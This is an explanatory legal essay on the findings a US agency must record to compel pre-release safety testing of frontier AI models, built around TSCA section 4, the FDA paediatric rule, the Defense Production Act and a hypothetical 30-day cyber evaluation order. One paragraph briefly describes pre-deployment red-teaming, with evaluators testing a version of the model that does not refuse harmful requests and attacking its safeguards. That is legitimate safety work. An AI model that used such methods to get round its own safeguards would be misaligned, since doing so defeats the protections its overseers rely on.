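# What an agency must put on record to compel safety testing of AI systems

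## What a testing order is and how courts review an agency's reasons

A testing order is a binding instruction from a government agency to a company to have a product tested and hand over the results. The company either pays for the tests or gives outside testers access to the product. The order does not itself ban anything. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been able to compel tests of chemicals since Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. Lawmakers have since proposed compulsory testing for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

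Before an agency can order testing, it must normally record findings, which are written conclusions of fact or judgment required by a statute or a court. A company that objects can challenge the order in court, and the judges can set it aside if a required finding is missing or unsupported by the evidence. Nobody can know at that stage whether the product is dangerous, so the judges review the agency's reasons for ordering the tests.

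### Testing, reporting, licensing and withdrawal

A reporting order makes a company disclose what it already knows or can readily look up, and section 8 of TSCA gives the EPA a power of this kind. A testing order costs the company more, because someone has to run an experiment to produce the information. Under a licensing scheme, a company may not go ahead until the agency approves. Anyone who wants to build a new railway line in the United States, for instance, first needs the consent of the Surface Transportation Board. A withdrawal order takes a product off the market, and the agency generally has to show that the product is harmful or breaks a standard. Requiring the same proof before a test would be circular, because an agency that could already prove the harm would have little need of the test.

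A testing order can have the effect of a short ban. A chemical usually stays on sale while the laboratory tests it, but an AI model that evaluators must examine before its release cannot reach customers for the weeks the examination takes. A court weighing the burden on the developer would probably count this delay as well as the cost of the tests.

### The path through court

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them, lets courts hear challenges only to final agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court explained that an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. An order to test by a fixed date, with penalties for refusal, clearly meets this test, but a letter inviting a company to volunteer its product for testing does not. For chemicals, section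 19 of TSCA lets a company petition a federal court of appeals within 60 days of the EPA's decision.

The judges then work from the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided, such as studies, letters from the company, staff analyses and public comments. Section 706 of the APA, in title 5 of the U.S. Code, directs them to review the whole record or the parts that a party cites. They do not hold a new trial with new experts.

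Courts also hold the agency to the reasons it gave at the time. This rule takes its name from *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility company. In 1943 the Supreme Court threw out an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission because the legal ground the Commission had stated did not support it. The Commission issued the same order again on a different ground, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, restated the principle that if an agency has given no reasoned basis for its action, a court may not supply one. Courts normally disregard reasons offered only after the decision, which lawyers call post hoc rationalisations.

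The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The EPA published a further explanation of an air-pollution plan after the Court had heard argument. The majority declined to consider it, noting that the Clean Air Act in any case confines review to what was in the file when the agency acted. So if an agency orders a safety test on thin reasons and the test reveals a serious danger, the result may justify a new order or a stronger measure, but it cannot repair the reasons for the original order.

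The standard of review depends on the kind of question. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they review choices that a statute leaves to the agency more lightly, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Supreme Court. Judges would therefore decide for themselves whether a law on "products" covers an AI model at all. Whether a particular model is worrying enough to test would mostly be a choice left to the agency. By default, courts review such choices under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, which asks whether the agency's reasoning was rational and complete.

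If the agency loses, the court chooses a remedy. Vacatur cancels the order. Remand sends the matter back to the agency, and some courts remand without vacatur, which leaves the order in force while the agency repairs its reasons. Since *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears much of this litigation, has weighed how serious the agency's error is against how much disruption vacatur would cause. The lawyer Sean Marotta pointed out in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* that the Supreme Court had never ruled on remand without vacatur. In either case, the agency can write better reasons and issue the same order, as the second *Chenery* decision shows.

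With a short test, though, the main dispute may come earlier, when the company asks for a stay, an order that suspends the agency's action while the case proceeds. The Supreme Court said in *Ohio* that judges deciding on a stay consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The challengers in that case stressed that they could never recover the money they spent on compliance. A developer facing a 30-day evaluation could make the same argument, and add that the evaluation would be over long before any final judgment. The agency would answer that a stay would let the company release the product untested.

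### What counts as arbitrary

The test that courts apply most often comes from *State Farm*. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with passive restraints, meaning airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the department's road-safety agency, estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It had assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave off. The agency concluded that it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit to weigh against a cost of around $1 billion. It rescinded the whole requirement, and insurers sued.

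The Supreme Court sent the matter back. An agency, White wrote, must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". That sentence is the core of the reasoned-decision requirement, the rule that an agency must explain its action by connecting the evidence before it to what it chose to do. He went on to name four ways in which a decision would normally be arbitrary:

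- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It left an important aspect of the problem out of account altogether.
- It gave an explanation that the evidence before it contradicts.
- Its decision is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

The road-safety agency made the second of these errors, because it dropped the entire requirement without considering whether to keep the airbag half. The Court added that an agency cannot simply recite "substantial uncertainty" as its justification. This matters for testing, because agencies order tests to resolve uncertainty. An agency that wants a test has to say what it does not know, why existing studies do not settle it, and how the chosen test would help.

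Under *State Farm*, judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, and they will uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if they can reasonably follow how the agency reached it.

### How much deference a technical judgment gets

Courts defer most to an agency when it makes a prediction at the edge of scientific knowledge. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once buried and sealed, would release nothing into the environment. The Commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain, but the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court held that a court reviewing this kind of scientific determination must generally be at its "most deferential". A forecast of what an untested AI model will be able to do is a similar kind of prediction, so an agency's lawyers would cite this case early.

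*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (Kavanaugh, 2025) concerned an 88-mile railway meant to carry crude oil out of Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and the Surface Transportation Board had produced more than 3,600 pages of analysis. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the Board's approval because the Board had noted, but not fully analysed, the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that judges should not micromanage an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of its analysis, so long as those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Courts ask whether the agency's action was "reasonable and reasonably explained".

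It is unclear how far this deference extends beyond environmental studies. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the standard of review under NEPA, modified it or announced a new one. Much of the Court's opinion relies on the fact that NEPA only requires a report and leaves the agency free to decide as it likes afterwards. Under a testing statute, by contrast, an agency has no authority to issue an order unless it can make the required findings. The deference in *Seven County* also helped a project go ahead, whereas a testing order imposes a burden on someone who will fight it. Still, Kavanaugh presented the passage on scientific predictions as settled administrative law in general, and an agency could fairly rely on it.

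A year earlier, the Supreme Court went the other way in *Ohio v. EPA*. The EPA had written a single plan to cut ozone-forming pollution in 23 states, choosing the controls that gave the most improvement for the money across all 23. During the comment period, critics warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out. Courts then suspended the legal basis for including 12 of the states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address. The agency's only response in the final plan was a clause keeping it in force for whichever states remained. Five justices found this inadequate. The clause showed that the EPA knew of the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation," the Court wrote. It suspended the plan for the challengers while the case went on.

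Critics of the ruling say the majority overrode a technical judgment on a flimsy basis. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, called the winning theory underdeveloped and said the EPA's method did not appear to depend on the number of states. Neal Fortin, in a commentary titled *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, objected that the Court had faulted the agency over a single oblique reference in a comment. Because the case was at the stay stage, the Court was also only predicting who would win later. Even so, the two cases are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. The railway board had explained that it stopped its analysis where it did because it had no authority over oil wells or refineries and their effects were speculative. In the majority's view, the EPA had not explained whether its method depended on the number of states.

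An agency that issues an order to one company without public comment must still answer objections. It will have fewer of them, but the company's own letters are in the file, and the *State Farm* rule that an agency must consider important aspects of the problem applies no matter who raised them. The duty also has a limit. In *Ohio*, the Supreme Court accepted that the EPA did not have to consider every possible combination of states.

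### Substantial evidence

Some statutes replace the default test with the substantial evidence standard, which requires evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as adequate to support a finding. The APA applies this standard to decisions an agency makes after a formal, trial-like hearing (5 U.S.C. § 706(2)(E)). Congress has also written it into statutes that involve no such hearing. Under section 19 of TSCA, for example, the EPA's test rules and orders must be supported by substantial evidence.

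"Substantial evidence" sounds more demanding than "arbitrary and capricious", but courts have disagreed about whether it is. In *Association of Data Processing v. Board of Governors* (1984), the D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by the future Justice Scalia, held that the two tests require the same factual support, since it would be arbitrary to act on facts that lack substantial evidence. The Fifth Circuit described the TSCA standard as the more rigorous of the two when it struck down the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991. *State Farm* falls somewhere between these positions, because the Court applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test but remarked that Congress had expected substantial evidence for the agency's findings.

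On whether the facts support an agency's decision, the D.C. Circuit's view is more persuasive, because it is hard to describe evidence that would satisfy one standard and fail the other. Substantial evidence concerns whether a given finding has support, while arbitrary-and-capricious review also covers the rest of the agency's reasoning. An agency could therefore prove every finding and still lose because it never considered an obvious, cheaper test. An agency that cannot know which court will hear the case would be wise to prepare for the stricter reading.

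### The testing section of TSCA

Section 4 of TSCA (15 U.S.C. § 2603) is the most detailed American model for compulsory testing, and cases on individual chemicals have established much of what its phrases mean. It gives the EPA more than one route to requiring a test. The agency makes a test rule after public comment, but it can issue a test order to named companies without that step. On some routes, a company can also accept the testing through a consent agreement.

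| Route | What the EPA must conclude | Instruments available |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment; existing information is insufficient to determine or predict its effects; testing is necessary to fill the gap | Rule, order or consent agreement |
| Exposure | Companies make or will make the chemical in substantial quantities, and either substantial quantities enter the environment or human exposure is significant or substantial; existing information is insufficient; testing is necessary | Rule only |
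| Need for another decision | New information is necessary for a listed purpose, such as reviewing the notice a company files for a new chemical or carrying out a risk evaluation | Rule, order or consent agreement |

Once the EPA has made the findings for the risk or exposure route, the statute provides that it "shall" require testing. The EPA has discretion over whether to require testing to inform another decision, but if it does, it must provide a statement of need, a requirement Congress added in 2016. It must explain why it needs the new information and how it used the information reasonably available to it. If it proceeds by order, it must also explain why an order is warranted instead of a rule or a consent agreement.

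Any rule or order must name the chemical, set out the test methods and, for chemicals already in use, give a reasonable deadline. When choosing methods and deadlines, the agency must consider the cost of the alternatives and whether laboratories and staff will be available. It must normally start with screening tests and use the results to decide whether more are necessary, but it can go straight to advanced tests if what it already knows justifies them. Companies that make or process the chemical must test it, and the EPA's *Industry Testing Requirements under TSCA Section 4* counts importers as manufacturers. Several companies may appoint one of them, or a qualified outsider, to do the testing for all. A company can get an exemption if its chemical is equivalent to one already tested and its own results would only duplicate the existing ones, but during a period of at least five years it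 may have to share the cost of the earlier testing. That arrangement suits a chemical that several firms make to the same formula, but it is hard to see two developers' AI models as equivalent in the same way.

### Evaluating a frontier model before release

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before the developer releases it. For example, to find out whether a model can attack computer networks, evaluators build an isolated imitation of a company's network, give the model a hacker's software tools, and set it a goal such as reaching a protected database. They run the exercise many times, because a model can succeed once and then fail, and they record how far it gets without help. Preparation takes much of the effort. A model that performs badly may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools or instructions, so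 they try several set-ups before drawing conclusions from a failure. They may also ask the developer for a version that does not refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, and then attack the safeguards separately. Evaluators depend on the developer for access, computing power and engineers who can answer questions.

### The hypothetical order

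The order in this example is hypothetical. It assumes that Congress has copied the testing section of TSCA into an AI law, replacing "chemical substance" with "AI model". An agency orders a developer to give evaluators 30 days' access to a new model before release, so that they can test whether it can attack computer networks without human help. The developer's previous model finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The developer trained the new model with 3×10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of the computing involved, and plans to offer it to 40 million users. It has already published its own report on the new model's cyber abilities. The evaluation will cost $4 million and the delay another $3 million.

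The invented law keeps the structure of section 4, so the agency's choice to issue an order limits the grounds it can use. The 40 million users are its most impressive figure, but exposure alone can justify a test only by rule, after public comment. The provision for tests that inform another decision is also of little use, because Congress copied only the testing section and left out the notices and risk evaluations that such a test would inform. The agency therefore has to show that the model may present an unreasonable risk, and its main evidence is that a different model succeeded in three out of ten attempts.

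## Whether a statute lets the agency compel the test

The hypothetical order relies on an invented statute that expressly authorises tests of AI models. A real agency would have to find its authority in laws that Congress has passed. Section 706 of the APA requires courts to set aside action that exceeds an agency's statutory authority, and this ground is separate from the arbitrary-and-capricious test. A court that finds no authority can therefore set aside a testing requirement without considering the agency's findings, however good they are. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost a compulsory testing programme in this way in 2002.

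### The paediatric drug rule

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the FDA must approve it as safe and effective for its intended use. Companies tested many drugs only on adults, because trials in children are expensive, hard to recruit for and ethically difficult. Doctors often gave children smaller doses of the adult drug, and sometimes got the dose wrong, because a child's body may process a drug quite differently from an adult's. In 1997 Congress created an incentive for companies to test drugs on children at the FDA's request, which could earn them six extra months of market exclusivity.

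The FDA expected that the incentive would leave many drugs untested, and in 1998 it made the tests compulsory. Under its Pediatric Rule, the maker of a new drug had to study it in children unless the FDA granted a waiver. To demand a study of a drug already on sale, the FDA had to show that the lack of adequate labelling could pose significant risks to children. It also had to show either that a substantial number of children used the drug for its labelled purposes or that the drug could benefit children meaningfully more than existing treatments. These conditions resemble the risk and exposure findings in TSCA. A company that refused to comply risked an injunction, fines and, in rare cases, the loss of the drug's approval.

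A physicians' association and two advocacy groups challenged the rule. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. FDA*, Judge Henry Kennedy (2002, *FDA Does Not Have The Authority to Require Pediatric Testing of Drugs*) ruled in their favour and barred the agency from enforcing it.

The FDA claimed authority under several parts of the drug statute. It cited its general power to make regulations for the statute's "efficient enforcement", but Kennedy held that this only lets the agency carry out tasks that Congress has assigned to it elsewhere. The FDA had a better argument under the labelling provisions. A label can be misleading if it omits material facts about a drug's customary use, and the FDA had extensive evidence that children commonly took some of these drugs. Kennedy called the question close. But the rule mainly affected new drugs, which had no customary use yet, and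 he found it hard to see how a power over labels could let the agency make companies study uses they did not claim.

Much of the dispute concerned the word "suggested". The statute required companies to show that a drug was safe for the uses "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its labelling. The FDA argued that a label could suggest use in children even while expressly disclaiming it, because doctors were known to prescribe such drugs to children routinely. Kennedy replied that the agency was confusing what a label suggests with what is foreseeable. The FDA's reading would let it regulate every unapproved use that a manufacturer knew to be common. He also quoted a 1992 speech in which David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, said that the agency could not make companies seek approval for uses they had not studied.

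The incentive programme also counted against the FDA. While the case was pending, Congress renewed the programme and set up a public fund, with $200 million for 2002, to pay others for studies that a manufacturer declined to do. The FDA cited a Senate report that described the rule and the incentive as working side by side. Kennedy gave the report little weight because other parts of the legislative history supported the opposite view. He reasoned that Congress had chosen to let the FDA request studies, and that the agency could not replace that choice with a power to require them.

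The challengers had also argued that the FDA never showed that missing labels put children at significant risk. Kennedy did not need to decide that point. He accepted that the rule might be better policy than the scheme Congress had chosen, but said that the rule's wisdom was not the issue. The FDA repeatedly noted that drug manufacturers were not complaining, but this did not help its case either. AI developers' willingness to cooperate with evaluators would likewise give an agency no power over a developer that refused.

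After the ruling, the administration backed a change in the law, KFF Health News reported in *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule*. In 2003 Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act, which required paediatric studies for many new drug applications and let the FDA order them for drugs already on sale, on conditions much like those in the old rule. The FDA could now compel studies based on the same kind of findings that had not been enough a year earlier.

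A district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and an agency could distinguish this one where Congress has set up no rival scheme. But Kennedy's reading of the drug statute did not depend on the rival scheme. He concluded that the rule lacked a sound basis in the statute before he turned to the incentives.

### Reading an old statute to cover AI

Kennedy decided the case under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case that also concerned compulsory monitoring. The federal fisheries agency had required some herring boats to pay for onboard observers, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not clearly make these boats pay for them. The Court held that judges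 must use independent judgment to decide what a statute means, and sent the case back without deciding who should pay.

An agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a court, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since. A claim that a decades-old statute covers AI models would have neither advantage. Congress can also give an agency discretion through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", but the court decides the limits of that discretion. The phrase "unreasonable risk" in TSCA probably gives the EPA some discretion over which chemicals to test, but no discretion to treat software as a chemical.

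The major questions doctrine makes the agency's task harder still. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Earlier that year, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court suspended a rule that required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated against Covid or tested weekly. The majority thought a workplace safety statute did not plainly authorise such a broad public health measure.

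It is debatable whether an order to test one AI model would raise a major question. The hypothetical order would cost the developer $7 million including the delay, far less than the measures in those cases. An agency would add that a test leaves the company free to release the model afterwards. The developer would reply that the court should look at the power the agency claims. If an old statute allows such an order, it allows one for every new frontier model, and the agency could control the timing of releases across the industry. In *West Virginia*, the Court considered the wider consequences of the EPA's reading and noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt a similar programme. An agency relying on an old statute should therefore expect the doctrine to apply. The doctrine would matter much less to the hypothetical order, because Congress named AI models in the invented law.

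### The Defense Production Act

The government has already used the Defense Production Act of 1950 on AI developers. The Act gives the President powers to direct private industry for national defence. Under section 705, the President may obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The President may also require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect records, premises and property. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

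Before using Section 705, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data. The second condition is similar to TSCA's requirement that existing information be insufficient, but it depends on who holds the data, not on whether a new experiment is necessary.

President Biden relied on these powers in an October 2023 executive order on AI, and the White House announced three months later that the government had used them to make leading developers report safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to notify the department every quarter if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions about how they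 protected their models from theft and what they had found in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

The developer in the hypothetical order used 3×10^26 operations, which would have put it well over the threshold. But the Commerce proposal was a reporting rule, so it would not have required the developer to run a new test or give anyone access to the model. A company that had run no red-team tests would presumably have had no results to report.

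Commerce had not adopted the proposal by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect these reports. No final rule appears to have followed. The revocation did not change section 705, so a president could direct Commerce to try again.

A future administration might claim that section 705 also covers testing. Its best argument would be that a model is the company's property, and that inspecting software properly requires running it. The developer would answer that inspecting property means examining what is already there, whereas an evaluation is an experiment that takes weeks and needs the company's engineers. The two sides would also dispute the purpose of the inquiry, because the President may only collect information needed to administer or enforce the Act. A survey of how much computing power the industry could supply in a crisis easily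 fits that purpose, but a test of whether a model can attack computer networks fits less well. The government could reply that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. After *Loper Bright*, a court would interpret the statute for itself, and would probably want clearer wording before it allowed compulsory experiments.

The Act also lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. The government could try to use this power to buy early access to a model. But Commerce's rules allow a supplier to refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a developer could say it does not supply a model it has not released. A purchase also would not normally stop the developer from releasing the model to everyone else before the evaluators finished.

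### Whether the Act is in force and exempt from the APA

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times. They lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to January 2026 and again to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A spending law that the President signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026) moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), so the Act is in force for now.

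A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the powers to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. If no extension passes by 11 December, it will be unclear whether section 705 remains in force. Its text lets the President collect information for two years after the Act ceases to have effect, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) omits section 705 from its list of four provisions that the expiry date does not affect.

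Section 709 exempts regulations made under the Act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, which contain the APA's usual procedures for rules and hearings. It instead requires publication and at least 30 days for public comment, except in urgent cases. The exemption does not cover sections 701 to 706, which govern judicial review, so a company could still argue that a Commerce rule was arbitrary or went beyond the statute. A demand from the President personally would be harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the APA.

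### Voluntary access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its opening section credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

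Under the order, officials must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by another law firm, Taft, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. No later order appears to have made access compulsory.

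An executive order cannot give an agency power over private companies that neither a statute nor the Constitution provides. Even if the President deleted the disclaimer, officials would still need a statute before they could force a developer to take part. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. That may be true politically, and developers who get used to a 30-day review might object less to a compulsory one.

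The disclaimer also leaves existing statutes unchanged, including section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A developer resisting a compulsory test would probably still cite the disclaimer as evidence of how the government understood its own powers, much as Kennedy used Kessler's speech. But the developer could not claim that Congress had chosen a voluntary scheme, which was an important part of the case against the FDA, because this scheme comes from the President.

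### Trade secrets

Even an agency with clear authority and sound findings may have to pay for the data it compels a company to submit. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides, and it had to submit such data to the EPA to register them for sale. The pesticide statute let the agency use one company's data when considering a competitor's application and disclose some of the data to the public.

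The Court considered what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for information that a company marked as a trade secret. If the EPA breached that guarantee by disclosing the data or using them for a competitor, it could be taking Monsanto's property. After Congress changed the statute in 1978, companies knew how the EPA could use their data, so a company that chose to register a pesticide could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the law offered. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could only claim compensation, and the Court would not stop the programme.

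An evaluator with early access to an AI model could learn much about how the developer built it and how its safeguards work. If the evaluator keeps this confidential, the developer will struggle to show that the government has taken anything. The developer's claim is much stronger if the agency publishes the details or passes them to a competitor. The June order calls for protection against such disclosure, and NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes its conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks.

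Congress could try to avoid paying compensation by stating in the statute that the agency may disclose test results, as it did for pesticides in 1978. It is unclear whether this would work for AI. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply the same reasoning to raisin growers who had to set aside part of their crop for the government. The Court explained that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a valuable government benefit, but selling raisins is not. AI developers do not currently need a federal licence to release a model, so they would compare themselves to the raisin growers. The government would reply that a model capable of attacking computer networks is more like a pesticide.

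Section 4 of TSCA lets anyone examine test results, except where section 14, on confidential information, provides otherwise. The invented law copies only section 4. Read literally, it would make the results of the hacking tests public, including any trade secrets they revealed. The developer could then have a claim for compensation even if every finding behind the hypothetical order was sound. Congress could avoid this by copying section 14 too.

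### Who can order an evaluation now

No federal body now appears to have the power to compel a general pre-deployment evaluation of a frontier model, though bills before Congress would create that power. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models, but it depends on agreements with their developers. Commerce also has a separate power to control exports through licences. The FDA can demand evidence before a company sells AI software as a medical device, but only about the medical use.

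Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, require companies to answer written questions. The commission used it in September 2025 to question seven companies that offer companion chatbots. The questions can cover tests a company has already run, but section 6(b) does not mention ordering new ones.

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's 2025 act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on their own risk assessments. It does not let a state agency choose a test or demand that the agency's evaluators get access to a model.

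Section 705 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to letting an agency compel the test. The developer in the hypothetical order has already published a cyber report. Until 11 December 2026, the President or Commerce could probably use section 705 to obtain the data behind that report, if they could tie the request to the Act's defence purposes. They would have a much weaker case for making the developer hand over its unreleased model for 30 days of testing.

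## The finding that the product may cause serious harm

To issue the hypothetical order, the agency has to find that the new model "may present an unreasonable risk", in the words of section 4 of TSCA. The phrase does not specify how much evidence the agency needs. If any possibility of harm were enough, every product on the market would qualify. Federal appeals courts considered the question when chemical manufacturers challenged three of the EPA's test rules in the 1980s.

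### A basis for suspicion

The most detailed of these rulings concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that factories use to make metal soaps and other industrial products. Manufacturing uses up all of the acid, so only workers come into contact with it. In 1986 the EPA required the acid's makers to run animal tests for damage to organs and to unborn young, and to study how the body takes up the chemical. A trade association and four companies challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the EPA could not require tests until it had shown that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not.

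In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, Chief Judge Wald (1988), writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected that argument. She held that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people come into contact with the chemical, and that it is toxic enough at that level of contact to present an unreasonable risk. Wald relied on the statute's structure. To restrict a chemical under section 6, the EPA then had to find that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, so "may present" in section 4 had to mean something less. A House committee had explained that an agency that could already establish the risk ought to regulate the chemical rather than require testing. The committee also wrote that the agency could not act on "mere conjecture or speculation", and Wald took her lower limit from that phrase.

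This threshold is easy to confuse with the substantial evidence standard that the court applies on review. The EPA has to identify facts that make it suspect harm, and the record has to support those facts, but the agency does not have to prove that harm is likely. In *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Weis (1988) noted that this is unusual, because judges normally check whether an agency had evidence for a fact, but under section 4 they look for evidence of "doubt and uncertainty".

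### How the EPA won on weak studies

The EPA's evidence that the acid was toxic had obvious gaps. One animal study had found malformed foetuses after a single dose, but the EPA itself called it unsuitable for assessing human risk. In one experiment, the rate of foetal toxicity was 71.1% among dosed animals and 4.4% among controls. However, the animals in these studies received 10 to 30 times the dose that the EPA expected a worker to get from a spill. The EPA answered that nobody had yet found a dose with no effect.

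The EPA also relied on the acid's structural similarity to valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that can harm developing embryos and the liver. The industry called the comparison speculative. Wald accepted it because the House committee had expected the EPA to compare chemicals of similar structure. She treated the flaws in the existing studies as a reason to run better ones. She added that if high-dose studies were not enough, the EPA would have to wait until the government paid for low-dose studies or a researcher happened to publish some.

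The EPA inferred skin contact with the acid from the way the industry worked, since it had no measurements from anyone's skin. About 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of the acid a year, at two manufacturing plants and around 100 processing plants, and jobs such as filling drums and taking samples could splash it on them. No federal rule required gloves, and the acid's mild smell gave workers little reason to keep away from it.

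The industry replied with a laboratory test of gloves and a survey of how companies used them. In the laboratory, two types of glove soaked in pure acid for seven hours without letting any through. But workers used five types, including cotton gloves with leather palms, and often handled the acid in mixtures, which can penetrate gloves more easily. The survey was even weaker, because the researchers visited no plants and questioned only managers, who knew their answers would go to the EPA. Even so, 25% of the companies reported occasional skin contact, and 20% said they did not monitor whether workers wore gloves.

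Wald held that the EPA could rely on inference even after the industry had produced evidence against it, unless that evidence showed that contact was only theoretical. A survey in which a quarter of companies reported contact did not show that. She also refused to limit testing to chemicals that people encounter repeatedly. Rare spills were enough to justify testing when a single dose might injure a foetus and hundreds of workers might have an accident.

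In January 1987 the court refused to suspend the rule, so the companies did the tests while the case was pending. They delivered the last results in June 1988, four months before the ruling. The EPA argued that this left the court nothing to decide. Wald disagreed only because the rule still required exporters of the acid to file notices, a duty that comes from a different section of TSCA. The invented AI law contains no such duty. To get a ruling, a developer that had complied with the hypothetical order would have to persuade the court that the agency was likely to order the same tests for its next model. Courts sometimes accept that argument when a dispute would end before a court could rule on it.

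### Fluoroalkenes and mesityl oxide

In *Ausimont*, decided eight months before Wald's ruling, the Third Circuit upheld a test rule for fluoroalkenes, four gases that manufacturers turn into products such as wall coverings and electrical insulation. Companies handle the gases in sealed equipment, partly because several are highly flammable. They described leaks as rare and brief, but their own monitoring survey showed that the workers present were not wearing respirators when concentrations rose above 2 parts per million. The companies and the EPA also disagreed about how many workers might breathe the gases, and the EPA conceded that it might have counted some twice.

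The EPA's case on toxicity varied from gas to gas. For vinylidene fluoride, it cited the gas's resemblance to another suspected carcinogen and published research linking the gas to cancer. The industry doubted that research. Weis thought the industry's evidence might count against a restriction but did not show that testing was unnecessary. He thought scientific curiosity alone could not justify an expensive experiment, but the EPA could act when "an existing possibility of harm raises reasonable and legitimate cause for concern".

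The EPA did less well with mesityl oxide, which manufacturers use to make an industrial solvent. The agency had stated in its own record that use of the chemical had declined and that only a few hundred workers were involved, in an enclosed environment with very limited potential for contact. At the hearing, the EPA said use was now increasing and spreading beyond the solvent. The manufacturers answered that use had fallen further and about 100 workers remained. Judge Jolly (1987), in *Shell Chemical Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, called the case close. The Fifth Circuit sent it back for new findings and suspended the rule in the meantime.

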